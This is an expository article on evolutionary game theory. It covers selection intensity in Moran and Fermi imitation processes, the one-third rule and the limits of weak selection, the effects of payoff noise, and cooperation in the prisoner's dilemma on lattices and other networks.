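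Away from weak selection, the two parameters behave differently. Traulsen and colleagues compared them in a stag hunt where mutual stag pays 4, mutual hare pays 2, and in a mismatch the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter 1. In a population of 20, stag hunters earn more when there are at least 12 of them, and exactly as much as hare hunters when there are 11. Their formulas give these probabilities that stag takes over:

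| Process | Starting with 8 stag hunters | Starting with 11 | Starting with 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Moran, w = 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.000003 | 0.50 | 0.999997 |

Even at its maximum intensity, the Moran process is closer to neutral drift than to the sharp threshold at β = 1. An individual with a payoff of 3 is at most 1.5 times as likely to reproduce as one with a payoff of 2, whatever the value of w. The Moran process therefore has no counterpart to the zero-noise limit.

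It also requires positive fitness. If a lone stag hunter earns −0.8, as in the version of the game for two alternating players, w must stay below 0.56. Adding a constant to all payoffs would fix this but weaken selection, because it brings the fitness ratios closer to 1. The Fermi rule works with negative payoffs at any selection intensity, and adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change it.

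Traulsen and Hauert explain that defining fitness as exp(w × payoff) removes both restrictions. The ratio of backward to forward steps is then exp(−wΔ), exactly as under the Fermi rule, so the fixation probabilities agree at every intensity. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) uses the same exponential mapping to derive the Fermi rule from a comparison of two individuals' fitness. This supports using the term selection intensity for both genetic and cultural evolution, but only with exponential fitness, because a given w in the original Moran process, such as 0.5, has no fixed equivalent in β.

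### The tanh equation

If each player in a very large population revises once per unit of time on average, the share x of A players changes at the rate T⁺ − T⁻. The two Fermi probabilities differ by tanh(βΔ/2), so

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2)

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on Δ, so β changes how fast the population moves but not where it goes. In the matching game, where each player gets 1 for a match, logit players kept a lasting majority only above β = 2, whereas imitators move away from an even split at every positive β and end up in one of the two conventions. Imitation has no critical temperature here because a player who ignores payoffs still copies somebody, which does not push the population towards an even split.

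With two strategies, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. It follows from the tanh equation when βΔ is small, because tanh(βΔ/2) is then close to βΔ/2. The factor β/2 only changes the unit of time.

Some applied papers instead associate the replicator equation with β = 1. For example, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) states that its Fermi process reduces to the replicator dynamic at an intensity of 1. This cannot be right in general, because β has units and its value depends on the currency in which payoffs are measured. At β = 1, raising the payoff difference from 1 to 5 makes the population move 2.1 times as fast under the tanh equation and five times as fast under the replicator equation. The equations are close only if all payoff differences are well below 2/β.

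LaCroix and Mohseni also describe the limit of infinite β as best response, which is true of the logit rule but not of imitation. Neither remark affects their results, which they calculate from the Fermi rule at an intensity of 5.

With only two strategies, the mistake about β = 1 is often harmless, since both equations have the same rest points and the same direction of change. It does affect the predicted speed, and with three or more strategies it can also affect the predicted path. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that a rule gives the replicator equation exactly if players copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. He also shows that a nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not.

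### Random payoffs and temperature

So far, all players with the same strategy have earned the same payoff. In practice, two cooperators may meet different partners or play different numbers of games. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) gave each individual a random number of interactions and found that the resulting variation in payoffs lowers the intensity of selection.

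The S-shape of the Fermi curve explains why. Suppose that A earns 1 more than B on average, but that luck adds or subtracts 1 from the difference with equal probability. A player then sees a difference of either 2 or 0. The average probability of copying the better strategy is:

| β | Without luck | With luck | β that would give the same result without luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5498 | 0.5493 | 0.198 |
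| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

At β = 0.2, the curve is almost straight, so good and bad luck cancel. At β = 2, it has begun to flatten, and good luck raises the probability by less than bad luck lowers it. Random payoffs therefore limit the effective intensity of selection. Even players who always copy the higher earner would appear to have a β of 1.10.

The replacement is only approximate, because no single value of β fits all payoff differences. If the average difference is 2 instead of 1, the same luck reduces a β of 2 to 1.37 rather than 1.05. Traulsen and colleagues derive a simple approximation for the average effect and then calculate corrections to it. A low β estimated from behaviour can come from careless copying or from payoffs that depended on luck.

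If random variation in payoffs is skewed, it can even reverse the direction of change. Suppose that hunting hare always yields 1, while hunting stag yields 10 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Stag has the higher average payoff when more than 10% of the population hunts it. But if players compare the payoffs of single games, most stag hunters do worse than hare hunters until stag hunting is common. At β = 1, stag spreads only when more than 32% already hunt it, and this threshold rises to 50% as β grows without bound. Changing the temperature in the tanh equation, by contrast, never moves the threshold.

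### Fluctuations that everyone shares

Luck can also affect everybody at the same time, as when a drought makes cooperation less rewarding for a whole population. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) studied payoffs that vary over time but not between individuals. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, model such shocks by adding a random amount to the payoff table, drawn afresh each time. Their players update by a Moran-type process with fitness exp(s × payoff), where s is the selection intensity. For a large population and weak selection, they obtain

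dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[Δ + s(1/2 − x)D²]

Here x is the share of cooperators, Δ is their average payoff advantage, and D is the standard deviation of that advantage. If the shocks change all payoffs by the same amount, D is zero and the noise has no effect. Otherwise, the second term favours the rarer strategy.

Suppose cooperators earn 0.1 less than defectors on average, s = 0.1, and the difference fluctuates with D = 2. Cooperation would die out without the fluctuations, but with them the two terms cancel at x = 0.25, and the population stays near one quarter cooperators.

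The minority benefits because it has more room to grow than to shrink. If 10% of the population cooperates, a shock that multiplies the fitness of cooperators by 2.72 raises their share of births to 23%. A shock that divides it by 2.72 lowers their share to 4%. The average is 13.6%, so unbiased fluctuations help cooperators.

Wang and colleagues count seven possible patterns in games with two strategies when the noise is proportional to the payoffs, compared with four without noise. In rock-paper-scissors, the noise can create a stable cycle, which the ordinary replicator equation never has with three strategies. But under weak selection, the noise matters only when it reaches about 1/√s, or roughly 3 payoff units at s = 0.1.

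The effect of environmental noise also depends on the update rule. Suppose players follow the Fermi rule and a new shock arrives before every comparison, with positive and negative shocks equally likely. The average of the tanh term still has the same sign as Δ, so the shocks slow the decline of cooperators but cannot stop it. They act like a higher temperature, whereas under the Moran-type process the same noise can keep both strategies in the population.

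## The one-third rule: what weak selection shows and where it misleads

A new strategy in a coordination game earns a low payoff while few others use it. A single mutant therefore cannot spread in an infinitely large population, but in a finite one it can spread by chance until its strategy is common enough to be the better choice. Under neutral drift, a single mutant takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues worked out when payoffs raise a mutant's chance above 1/N.

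Call the mutant's strategy A and everyone else's B. Let A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. In a coordination game, a > c and d > b. The two strategies earn the same when the share of A players is

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

Payoffs reduce A's share of the population when it is below x* and increase it when it is above x*, so x* is the barrier that A has to cross. The one-third rule states that, in a large population under weak selection, a single A mutant takes over with probability above 1/N if x* is less than 1/3. In the stag hunt with payoffs 1, −0.8, 0.9 and 0, the barrier is 1/9 for hare and 8/9 for stag, so selection favours a lone hare hunter and opposes a lone stag hunter.

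### Where the third comes from

The rule follows from the fixation formula for Fermi imitation, φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …). Here γⱼ = exp(−βΔⱼ), and Δⱼ is A's payoff advantage when j players use it. For small β, the product of the first k of these terms is about 1 − β(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ). Δ₁ appears in all N − 1 products, Δ₂ in N − 2 of them, and so on, which gives

φ₁ ≈ 1/N + (β/N²)[(N − 1)Δ₁ + (N − 2)Δ₂ + … + Δ_N₋₁]

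The mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the sum in brackets is positive. The sum weights each payoff advantage Δⱼ by N − j, and the average of j under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Since Δⱼ changes linearly with j, its weighted average is its value at j = (N + 1)/3. So selection favours the mutant if A earns more than B when about a third of the population uses A.

The weights also reflect how often the number of A players leaves each value under neutral drift. That number starts at 1 and moves up or down at random until it reaches 0 or N. It leaves each intermediate value j an average of 2(N − j)/N times. Every invasion passes through low numbers, but few reach high ones, so payoffs at low numbers have more chances to affect the outcome. Averaged over all these moves, A's share of the population is about one third.

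### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Nowak and colleagues applied the rule to a prisoner's dilemma repeated between the same two players. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 from before, four rounds give these totals:

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

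The barrier for tit-for-tat is (4 − 3)/(12 − 3 − 8 + 4) = 0.2, which is below one-third, so selection favours a single tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors. With these payoffs, the barrier is below one-third whenever the game lasts more than three rounds.

In this example, though, the population must have at least ten players, according to the exact condition Nowak and colleagues derive for each population size N. In a very small population, a player's partner is also a large part of the competition. With only two players, the tit-for-tat player earns 3 and the defector 8.

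In an infinite population, always defecting is evolutionarily stable, so selection eliminates any small group of tit-for-tat players. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for finite populations. A strategy is stable in a population of size N only if a single mutant has lower fitness and takes over with a probability below 1/N. Always defecting meets the first condition, but in this example it fails the second if selection is weak and there are at least ten players.

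### Why β must be compared with 1/N

The next table gives the exact probability, as a multiple of 1/N, that one tit-for-tat player takes over the population under the Fermi rule. Players receive their average payoff over all partners.

| β | 20 players | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.003 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

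The one-third rule is right in the top two rows but wrong in most of the bottom two. The population size at which it fails depends on β. At β = 0.01, for example, the multiple falls from 1.11 with 1,000 players to 0.55 with 2,000. Nowak and colleagues show that, at any fixed selection intensity, the probability of crossing such a barrier goes to zero as the population grows.

At β = 0.1, a payoff difference of 1 has little effect on any single decision to copy. But in a population of 1,000, tit-for-tat has a lower payoff until about 200 players use it, and the small biases against copying it multiply as it spreads. The payoff disadvantages add up to about 101, so the chance of reaching that point shrinks roughly as exp(−101β).

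"Weak selection" can therefore mean either that β times a payoff difference is small, so each comparison is nearly random, or that this product is still small after multiplying by N, so chance dominates the whole takeover. The one-third rule needs the second, stricter condition. *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) accordingly requires a selection intensity far below 1/N. If players added up their payoffs over all partners instead of averaging them, β would have to be far below 1/N².

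In *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, Sample and Allen (2016) take β to zero and N to infinity, one after the other. They get the one-third rule if β goes to zero first, but if N goes to infinity first, no mutant in a coordination game has a fixation probability above 1/N, however low its barrier.

A comparison between the two strategies is more robust. Sample and Allen prove that, in either order, a single A mutant is more likely to take over a B population than the reverse if a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, this condition means that A is risk-dominant, with the barrier below one half. Tit-for-tat meets the condition, since 12 + 3 is more than 8 + 4. With 20 players at β = 1, a lone tit-for-tat player has only 13% of the neutral chance of taking over, but a lone defector among tit-for-tat players is about 3.6 billion times less likely to take over than the lone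 tit-for-tat player.

### Why modellers assume weak selection

One defence of weak selection is that any single game is only one of many influences on how many offspring an animal has or whom a person copies. This is a good reason to expect β to be small, but not to expect it to be small compared with 1/N. A game that changes an animal's number of offspring by 0.1% is a minor influence, but in a population of 100,000 it creates strong selection, because 0.001 × 100,000 is 100, well above 1.

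The other defence is that weak selection makes the mathematics tractable by replacing products of exponentials with sums, so the conditions for success become simple inequalities between payoffs. Sample and Allen point out that exact calculations can be provably hard when a population has a complicated structure. Tractability is a good reason to start with weak selection, but it isn't evidence that selection in any real population is weak.

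### Which copying rules obey the one-third rule

Nowak and colleagues derived the rule for the Moran process, and the argument above used Fermi imitation. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues consider any imitation rule in which a player copies another with probability g(βΔ), where Δ is how much more the other earns. Near β = 0, g matters only through g(0), the probability of copying someone who earns the same, and g′(0), its slope at zero. If both are positive, the one-third rule holds.

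Such rules also give the same fixation probabilities up to second order in β, once each rule's β is multiplied by 2g′(0)/g(0), which is 1 for the Fermi rule. The probabilities start to differ at third order. Fixation times, relative to their neutral value, agree only to first order.

Players may be reluctant to change strategy at all. György Szabó and Christoph Hauert used the copying probability 1/[1 + exp(α − βΔ)], in which a positive α makes copying rarer. At α = 2, a player copies someone with the same payoff with probability 0.12 instead of 0.5. This has the same effect on the chance of takeover as multiplying β by 1.76, because payoffs change a small copying probability by a larger proportion, and only the ratio of forward to backward steps affects who takes over.

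Some rules have no weak-selection limit. If players copy only those who earn more than they do, as in Fontanari's rule that reproduces the replicator equation, g(0) is zero. The population then always moves toward the strategy that earns more, and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors is certain to fail at every positive β.

Wu and colleagues also built a rule that does have a weak-selection limit but breaks the one-third rule. It puts the cube of βΔ in the Fermi formula:

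P(copy) = 1/[1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)]

The slope of this curve is zero at Δ = 0, so the terms in β and β² vanish. The sum that determines whether the mutant beats the neutral chance then contains Δⱼ³ instead of Δⱼ. Cubing gives large payoff differences more weight, and when the barrier is below one half, the largest differences arise where A is common and does well. For large populations, the critical barrier therefore rises from 0.333 to about 0.377. A mutant with a barrier of 0.35 would beat the neutral chance under this rule but not under Fermi imitation. The example is artificial, but people who barely notice small payoff differences might behave somewhat like this.

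When selection is not weak, the choice of update rule matters much more. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, looked for pairs of a fitness-based process and an imitation rule that give the same fixation probabilities in every game at every β. They assumed that imitators respond only to payoff differences, and that the probabilities of copying someone who earns Δ more and someone who earns Δ less sum to one. The only such pair is exponential fitness with Fermi imitation.

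### Long-run rankings when mutations are rare

With three or more strategies, modellers usually want to know how common each one is in the long run. They often assume, as in the two-strategy case, that mutations are rare enough for the population to move from one uniform state to another. If everyone defects, for example, the probability of a move to cooperation is proportional to the chance that a single cooperator takes over. The model then reduces to a Markov chain with one state per strategy, and the fixation formula gives the transition probabilities.

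Suppose there are cooperators (C), defectors (D) and loners (L), who stay out of the game. Write D→C for the probability that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, give the long-run shares for three strategies. The share of time in which everyone cooperates is proportional to

(D→C)(L→C) + (D→L)(L→C) + (L→D)(D→C)

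Each term corresponds to a set of arrows leading from the other two states to cooperation, as in the method for finding stochastically stable conventions. The shares of D and L have the same form.

The method fails if two strategies can coexist for a long time. In the snowdrift game with 20 players at β = 1, a population took about six billion steps to become uniform, so for the method to work, new mutants would have to appear even less often than that. Antal and colleagues note that in such games the highest mutation rate at which the method works falls exponentially with population size.

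### How rankings change with β

Antal and colleagues give an example with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other is a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Loner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defectors earn at least as much as cooperators whatever the others do, yet under weak selection with rare mutations, cooperators are the most common. Antal and colleagues show that a strategy's rank under these conditions depends on the sum of its advantages over the others in pairwise contests, each measured by a + b − c − d, the quantity used to test for risk dominance. Cooperators score −2 against defectors and 10 against loners, who stay out of the game, for a total of 8. Defectors score 2 against cooperators and 2 against loners, for a total of 4. Cooperators are more common than defectors because their large advantage over loners outweighs their small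 disadvantage against defectors.

The cooperators' lead disappears at a very low β. For 20 players under the Fermi rule, the rare-mutation method gives these long-run shares:

| β | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.005 | 36.3% | 36.0% | 27.7% |
| 0.01 | 38.0% | 38.9% | 23.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 85.0% | 4.8% |

Defectors overtake cooperators at a β of about 0.007. Cooperators still replace loners more easily than defectors do, but defectors then replace the cooperators and are themselves hard to replace. Antal and colleagues show that in a large population, defectors lead even under weak selection if the mutation probability times N exceeds 2.

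Jeong and colleagues studied a similar game in which cooperators pay a cost c to give their partner a benefit b. Loners get a fixed payoff g, as does anyone who meets one. With N = 10,000 players, they compared selection intensities of 0.01/N and 100/N, both small in absolute terms. In a well-mixed population, cooperators outnumbered defectors at the lower intensity if b was more than about five times c, and at the higher intensity if g was greater than c. Defectors replace cooperators because they save the cost c, and loners replace defectors because they gain g, so cooperation lasts longer than defection when g is greater than c.

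A similar reversal occurs in a game with punishment. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) analysed a public goods game in a population of 100. Each member of a group of five can contribute 1 to a common pool, which is tripled and shared equally, so contributors get back only 0.6 of their own contribution. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1. Under weak selection, punishers are the most common, ahead of defectors and of cooperators who don't punish, but at moderate intensities defectors are the most common. Reporting only the weak-selection result could make the model seem to explain why people punish, even though it predicts defection at a higher β.

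The payoffs may explain why defectors gain. When nobody defects, punishers and other cooperators earn the same, so either can replace the other by drift. Once the punishers are gone, defectors can invade. A lone punisher among defectors then earns less than they do, because it has to contribute and pay to fine them. Under weak selection, the punisher could still take over by luck, but this becomes much less likely as β rises.

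Checking the strong-selection limit as well does not solve the problem, because a model can give the same ranking in both limits and a different one in between. Wu, García and colleagues prove this for any smooth, strictly increasing imitation function and a large enough population. For any chosen β, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies are equally common both at β = 0 and as β grows without bound, but at least two of them swap ranks at the chosen β.

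To find out how common such changes are, they drew millions of payoff matrices at random and calculated the rankings for 30 players under the Fermi rule. At least one pair of strategies swapped ranks in about a quarter of the games with three strategies, in more than half of those with four, and in almost all of those with eight.

These figures need careful interpretation because eight strategies form 28 pairs, while three strategies form only three, so there are more opportunities for a swap. Some swaps also involve strategies that are rare or almost equally common, which may not matter for the question a model addresses. And the games that researchers study are not random matrices. Even so, the results mean that anyone who applies a weak-selection ranking of many strategies to a population where selection may be stronger needs to show that the ranking still holds.

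### Conclusions that hold at every β

In a game with two players and two strategies, if players imitate each other in a well-mixed population, the strategy that is more common under weak selection is more common at every intensity. A's payoff advantage changes linearly with the number of A players, so its advantages in the states with j and N − j A players add up to the same total for every j. If this total is positive, A's advantage in one state of each pair is larger than any disadvantage in the other. Any increasing copying function then favours A over the pair as a whole, whatever the value of β. For imitation by pairwise comparison, Antal and colleagues report that this result does not depend on the mutation rate either.

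With more than two players per game, the payoff difference need not change linearly, so the argument fails. Under the Fermi rule, the ranking of two strategies still doesn't change with β, because the long-run odds depend only on β times the sum of the payoff differences. But Wu, García and colleagues found a three-player game in which the ranking does change if the logistic curve is replaced by the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, as in the probit rule. The two curves look almost the same and differ mainly in how quickly the probability of copying a much lower earner goes to zero. This difference has little effect under weak selection but a large one at high β.

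Simulations of populations on networks give some further support to weak-selection results. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, derived weak-selection formulas for how often players on a network provide benefits to their neighbours. They tested these formulas on networks of 50 players at an intensity of 0.05, which is 2.5 times 1/N, and at higher intensities, and found the results "qualitatively robust". Their simulations covered only games with two strategies, where rankings are less likely to change than in games with many. But Wu, García and colleagues point to earlier work on structured populations in which the ranking changed with selection intensity even in two-player games with two strategies.

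## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice: cooperation at intermediate noise

In a large well-mixed population, imitators end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma at every positive β. If each player has a few fixed neighbours, cooperators can survive by playing mostly with each other. On some networks they survive only at intermediate noise, and die out when players respond to payoffs either very precisely or hardly at all.

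### Four neighbours and a temptation to defect

Szabó and Tőke placed their players on a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has four neighbours. Each player either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them, and adds up the payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | b | 0 |

The temptation to defect, b, lies between 1 and 2. At each step, a random player compares total payoffs with one random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi imitation rule with noise level K.

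In this 1998 model, players also played against themselves, which gave every cooperator an extra 1 and every defector nothing. Cooperators survived up to b = 1.847 at K = 0.1 but only up to 1.664 at K = 0.5, so noise seemed to hurt them. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, dropped the self-play and measured the threshold over a much wider range of K. They ran Monte Carlo simulations on grids of 400 to 2,000 players a side, raising b at each K until the cooperators disappeared.

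Without self-play, the threshold is highest at a K of about 0.32, or a β of about 3. It falls to 1 as K approaches either zero or infinity. Even near the peak, cooperators die out if defectors earn 8% more from each cooperating partner, since Szabó and Fáth give a threshold of 1.073 at K = 0.4. At b = 1.03, cooperators survive only when K is between 0.084 and 1.151.

These values of K apply to summed payoffs. In *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, Sakamoto and Ueda (2024) averaged payoffs over the four neighbours instead, which makes a given K four times as noisy. On a 32 by 32 grid of players, with a slightly different payoff table, they found that the boundaries of the region where both strategies coexist change direction at roughly K = 0.05, equivalent to 0.2 with summed payoffs.

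Very high noise can appear to favor cooperators in a simulation. In *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Wu and Holme (2009) started with half the players cooperating. They note that the average share of cooperators returns to one half as K grows without bound and imitation becomes neutral drift. At a large but finite K, defectors keep a slight advantage, but a simulation may stop long before they take over.

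### How errors help a row of cooperators

Suppose b = 1.03 and cooperators fill half the grid, up to a straight edge. A cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it earns 1.03, so the defector is likely to copy it. If the next defector along does the same, the new row has two adjacent cooperators. Each earns 2, with 1 coming from the other and 1 from the cooperator behind it.

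The defector at either end of this pair also touches two cooperators, and earns 2.06. Without noise, a cooperator in the pair always switches when it compares itself with this defector, and the defector never copies the cooperator. At K = 0.3, the payoff difference of 0.06 has little effect, so the cooperator switches with probability 0.55 and the defector switches with probability 0.45. The defectors in front of the pair earn only 1.03, and still copy a cooperator in the pair with probability 0.96. The new row therefore has a better chance of lasting until more cooperators join it.

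The same pattern holds for other neighbouring pairs:

| Cooperating neighbours of the cooperator | Cooperating neighbours of the defector | Cooperator's lead | Defector copies, K near 0 | K = 0.3 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.66 |

When a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the defector earns slightly more, by b − 1 per cooperating neighbour. When the cooperator has one more, it earns nearly 1 more than the defector. Noise helps cooperators if K is large enough to mask the small differences and small enough to preserve the large ones. At b = 1.03, this means a K somewhere between 0.09 and 1, close to the range in which cooperators survived in the simulations. This would also explain why the threshold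 for b falls to 1 as K goes to zero, since a very small K can mask only a very small b − 1.

Wu and Holme explain the optimum similarly. They point out that cooperators at the border of a cluster earn more on average than the defectors there, but that the highest earners are defectors with three cooperating neighbours. Players who always copy a higher earner spread the strategy of these few defectors.

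### Triangles make errors unnecessary

The kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet only at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles and so again has four neighbours. Szabó and colleagues found no optimal noise level above zero on this lattice. The threshold is 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily as K rises.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain the difference by following one triangle of cooperators among defectors at low noise:

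1. Each cooperator earns 2 from the other two. The defectors next to them earn b, and all other defectors earn 0.
2. One of the neighbouring defectors copies a cooperator. The newcomer has only one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 1 and may soon switch back.
3. The cooperator it copied now earns 3. The remaining defector in their shared triangle touches both of them and earns 2b.
4. If 2b is less than 3, this defector is likely to copy the cooperator that earns 3. A second triangle of cooperators is then complete, and each of its members earns at least 2.

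The condition in the last step gives the threshold of 3/2. No step requires a player to copy someone who earns less, and noise mainly breaks up completed triangles. The growth stops where two branches of cooperators approach the same defector, because a defector that touches cooperators in two different triangles earns at least 2b, which is more than 2. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist.

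Triangles help cooperation only if they link up across the network. In another structure Szabó and colleagues tested, players form groups of four who are all neighbours of one another, and each player has one link to another group. This network has more triangles per player than the kagome lattice, but none of them connect one group to another, and its phase diagram is almost the same as the square grid's.

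| Network with four neighbours each | Triangles | Cooperators as K goes to 0 | K with the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | None | Die out | About 0.32 |
| Linked groups of four | Only within groups | Die out | Close to the square grid's |
| Random network | Almost none | Die out | About 0.37 |
| Kagome lattice | Linked throughout | Survive | 0 |
| Random network of triangles | Linked throughout | Survive | 0 |

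Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperators survive the zero-noise limit wherever overlapping triangles span the whole network, except in one-dimensional arrangements. Results on other networks mostly fit this conjecture: cooperators survive on the triangular lattice and on a square grid with eight neighbours, and die out on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. But the supporting cases also include the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours per player. Links between nearest neighbours form no triangles on that lattice either, so it is a counterexample if cooperators survive there.

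The two random networks show that cooperation does not need a spatial layout. Among the networks Vukov and colleagues compared, the random network of triangles had the highest threshold at low noise, and the random network with almost no triangles had the highest threshold when K was above about 0.4. Longer loops hurt cooperators in both cases because branches of cooperators meet and leave defectors between them who can exploit both branches.

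A threshold also doesn't measure how common cooperators are below it. On a square grid with eight neighbours and b = 1.04, Wu and Holme found that the share of cooperators has one peak at K = 0 and another at an intermediate K. So noise can make cooperation more common even where cooperators would survive without it.

The optimum also depends on how players choose which neighbour to consider copying. In *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Wang and Perc (2010) let players pick a neighbour with probability proportional to exp(w × the neighbour's payoff), then decide whether to copy it by the Fermi rule. At w = 0, the usual random choice, the optimum on the square grid was at a K of about 0.37 with their payoffs. At w = 2, the threshold instead had a minimum at intermediate K. At first, preferring successful neighbours helped defectors, who quickly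 replaced the cooperators around them. The few remaining clusters of cooperators then spread among defectors who had nobody left to exploit.

### Why K is not a temperature here

K is not a true temperature in this model, although physicists often call it one. A Boltzmann distribution gives every state a positive probability, but players who only imitate others cannot bring back a lost strategy, so once everyone defects, the probability of any other state is zero. On a finite grid, one strategy eventually takes over, although Szabó and Fáth note that the time needed grows very rapidly with the size of the grid.

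Imitation violates detailed balance, the condition that the flows between each pair of states cancel, even while both strategies are present. A lone cooperator among defectors can become a defector by copying a neighbor, but no single step can reverse this because it has no cooperating neighbor to copy. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) excludes imitation from its thermodynamic treatment of lattice games on the grounds that it drives the system far from the Boltzmann distribution.

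The phase diagram rules out a thermal equilibrium. This game has a potential, equal to −(b − 1) for each pair of neighbouring cooperators and 0 for all other pairs. In a Boltzmann distribution, raising K can never raise the average potential. At b = 1.03, however, the imitators' average potential is 0 when K is below 0.084 and negative while cooperators survive, then rises back to 0 when K is above 1.151.

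Logit players with the same payoffs would follow the Boltzmann distribution and have no such threshold. At b = 1.03, a logit player with two cooperating neighbours gains only 0.06 by defecting, so at K = 0.3 about 45% of such players would cooperate at any given time. Raising b would lower this share but never bring it to zero.

The way cooperation disappears among imitators also differs from the way a magnet loses its magnetisation. Just below the threshold, cooperators live in small colonies that wander, split, merge and sometimes vanish. An epidemic near extinction behaves similarly: infection spreads only by contact, and cannot return once everyone has recovered. Physicists group such processes in the directed percolation class, whose members follow the same power laws near the threshold even though their details differ. On a two-dimensional lattice, the share of cooperators is proportional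 to

(threshold − b)^0.58

Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.56 and 0.59 at their two noise levels, which agree with this value within the error. The corresponding exponent for magnetisation in the two-dimensional Ising model is 1/8. Halving the distance between b and its threshold lowers the share of cooperators by a third, while halving the distance to the critical temperature in the Ising model lowers the magnetisation by only 8%.

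### The same networks under weak selection

As K grows without bound, selection in the lattice model becomes weak, and exact or nearly exact formulas are available. Studies of weak selection usually assume that a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to raise each neighbour's payoff. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) that whether a network helps cooperators depends on the order of events in an update.

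Under death–birth updating, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. In a large population, a single cooperator then has a better than neutral chance of taking over if

benefit/cost > k

where k is the number of neighbours. The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty site. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives one more benefit, and pays k costs.

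Birth–death updating is the Moran process, except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The cooperator and defector being compared are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector has this cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help, so defectors have the advantage however large the benefit is. Helping a neighbour is self-defeating because it makes the neighbour more likely to replace the helper. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) extends the defectors' advantage to every network in which all players have the same total strength of links.

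*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) shows that Fermi imitation of one random neighbour and birth–death updating lead to the same equation under weak selection, so defectors always win. This agrees with the right-hand end of the phase diagram, where the threshold falls to 1. At K = 0.3, however, a square grid does help cooperators who spread by Fermi imitation, an effect that cannot be seen by studying only the weak-selection limit.

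The gap arises because, under weak selection, drift almost entirely determines how the strategies are arranged. A cooperator and the defector next to it then have the same average number of cooperating neighbours, and the defector earns slightly more. At lower K, payoffs also shape the clusters. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours tend to disappear, and those left at the border earn more on average than the defectors they face.

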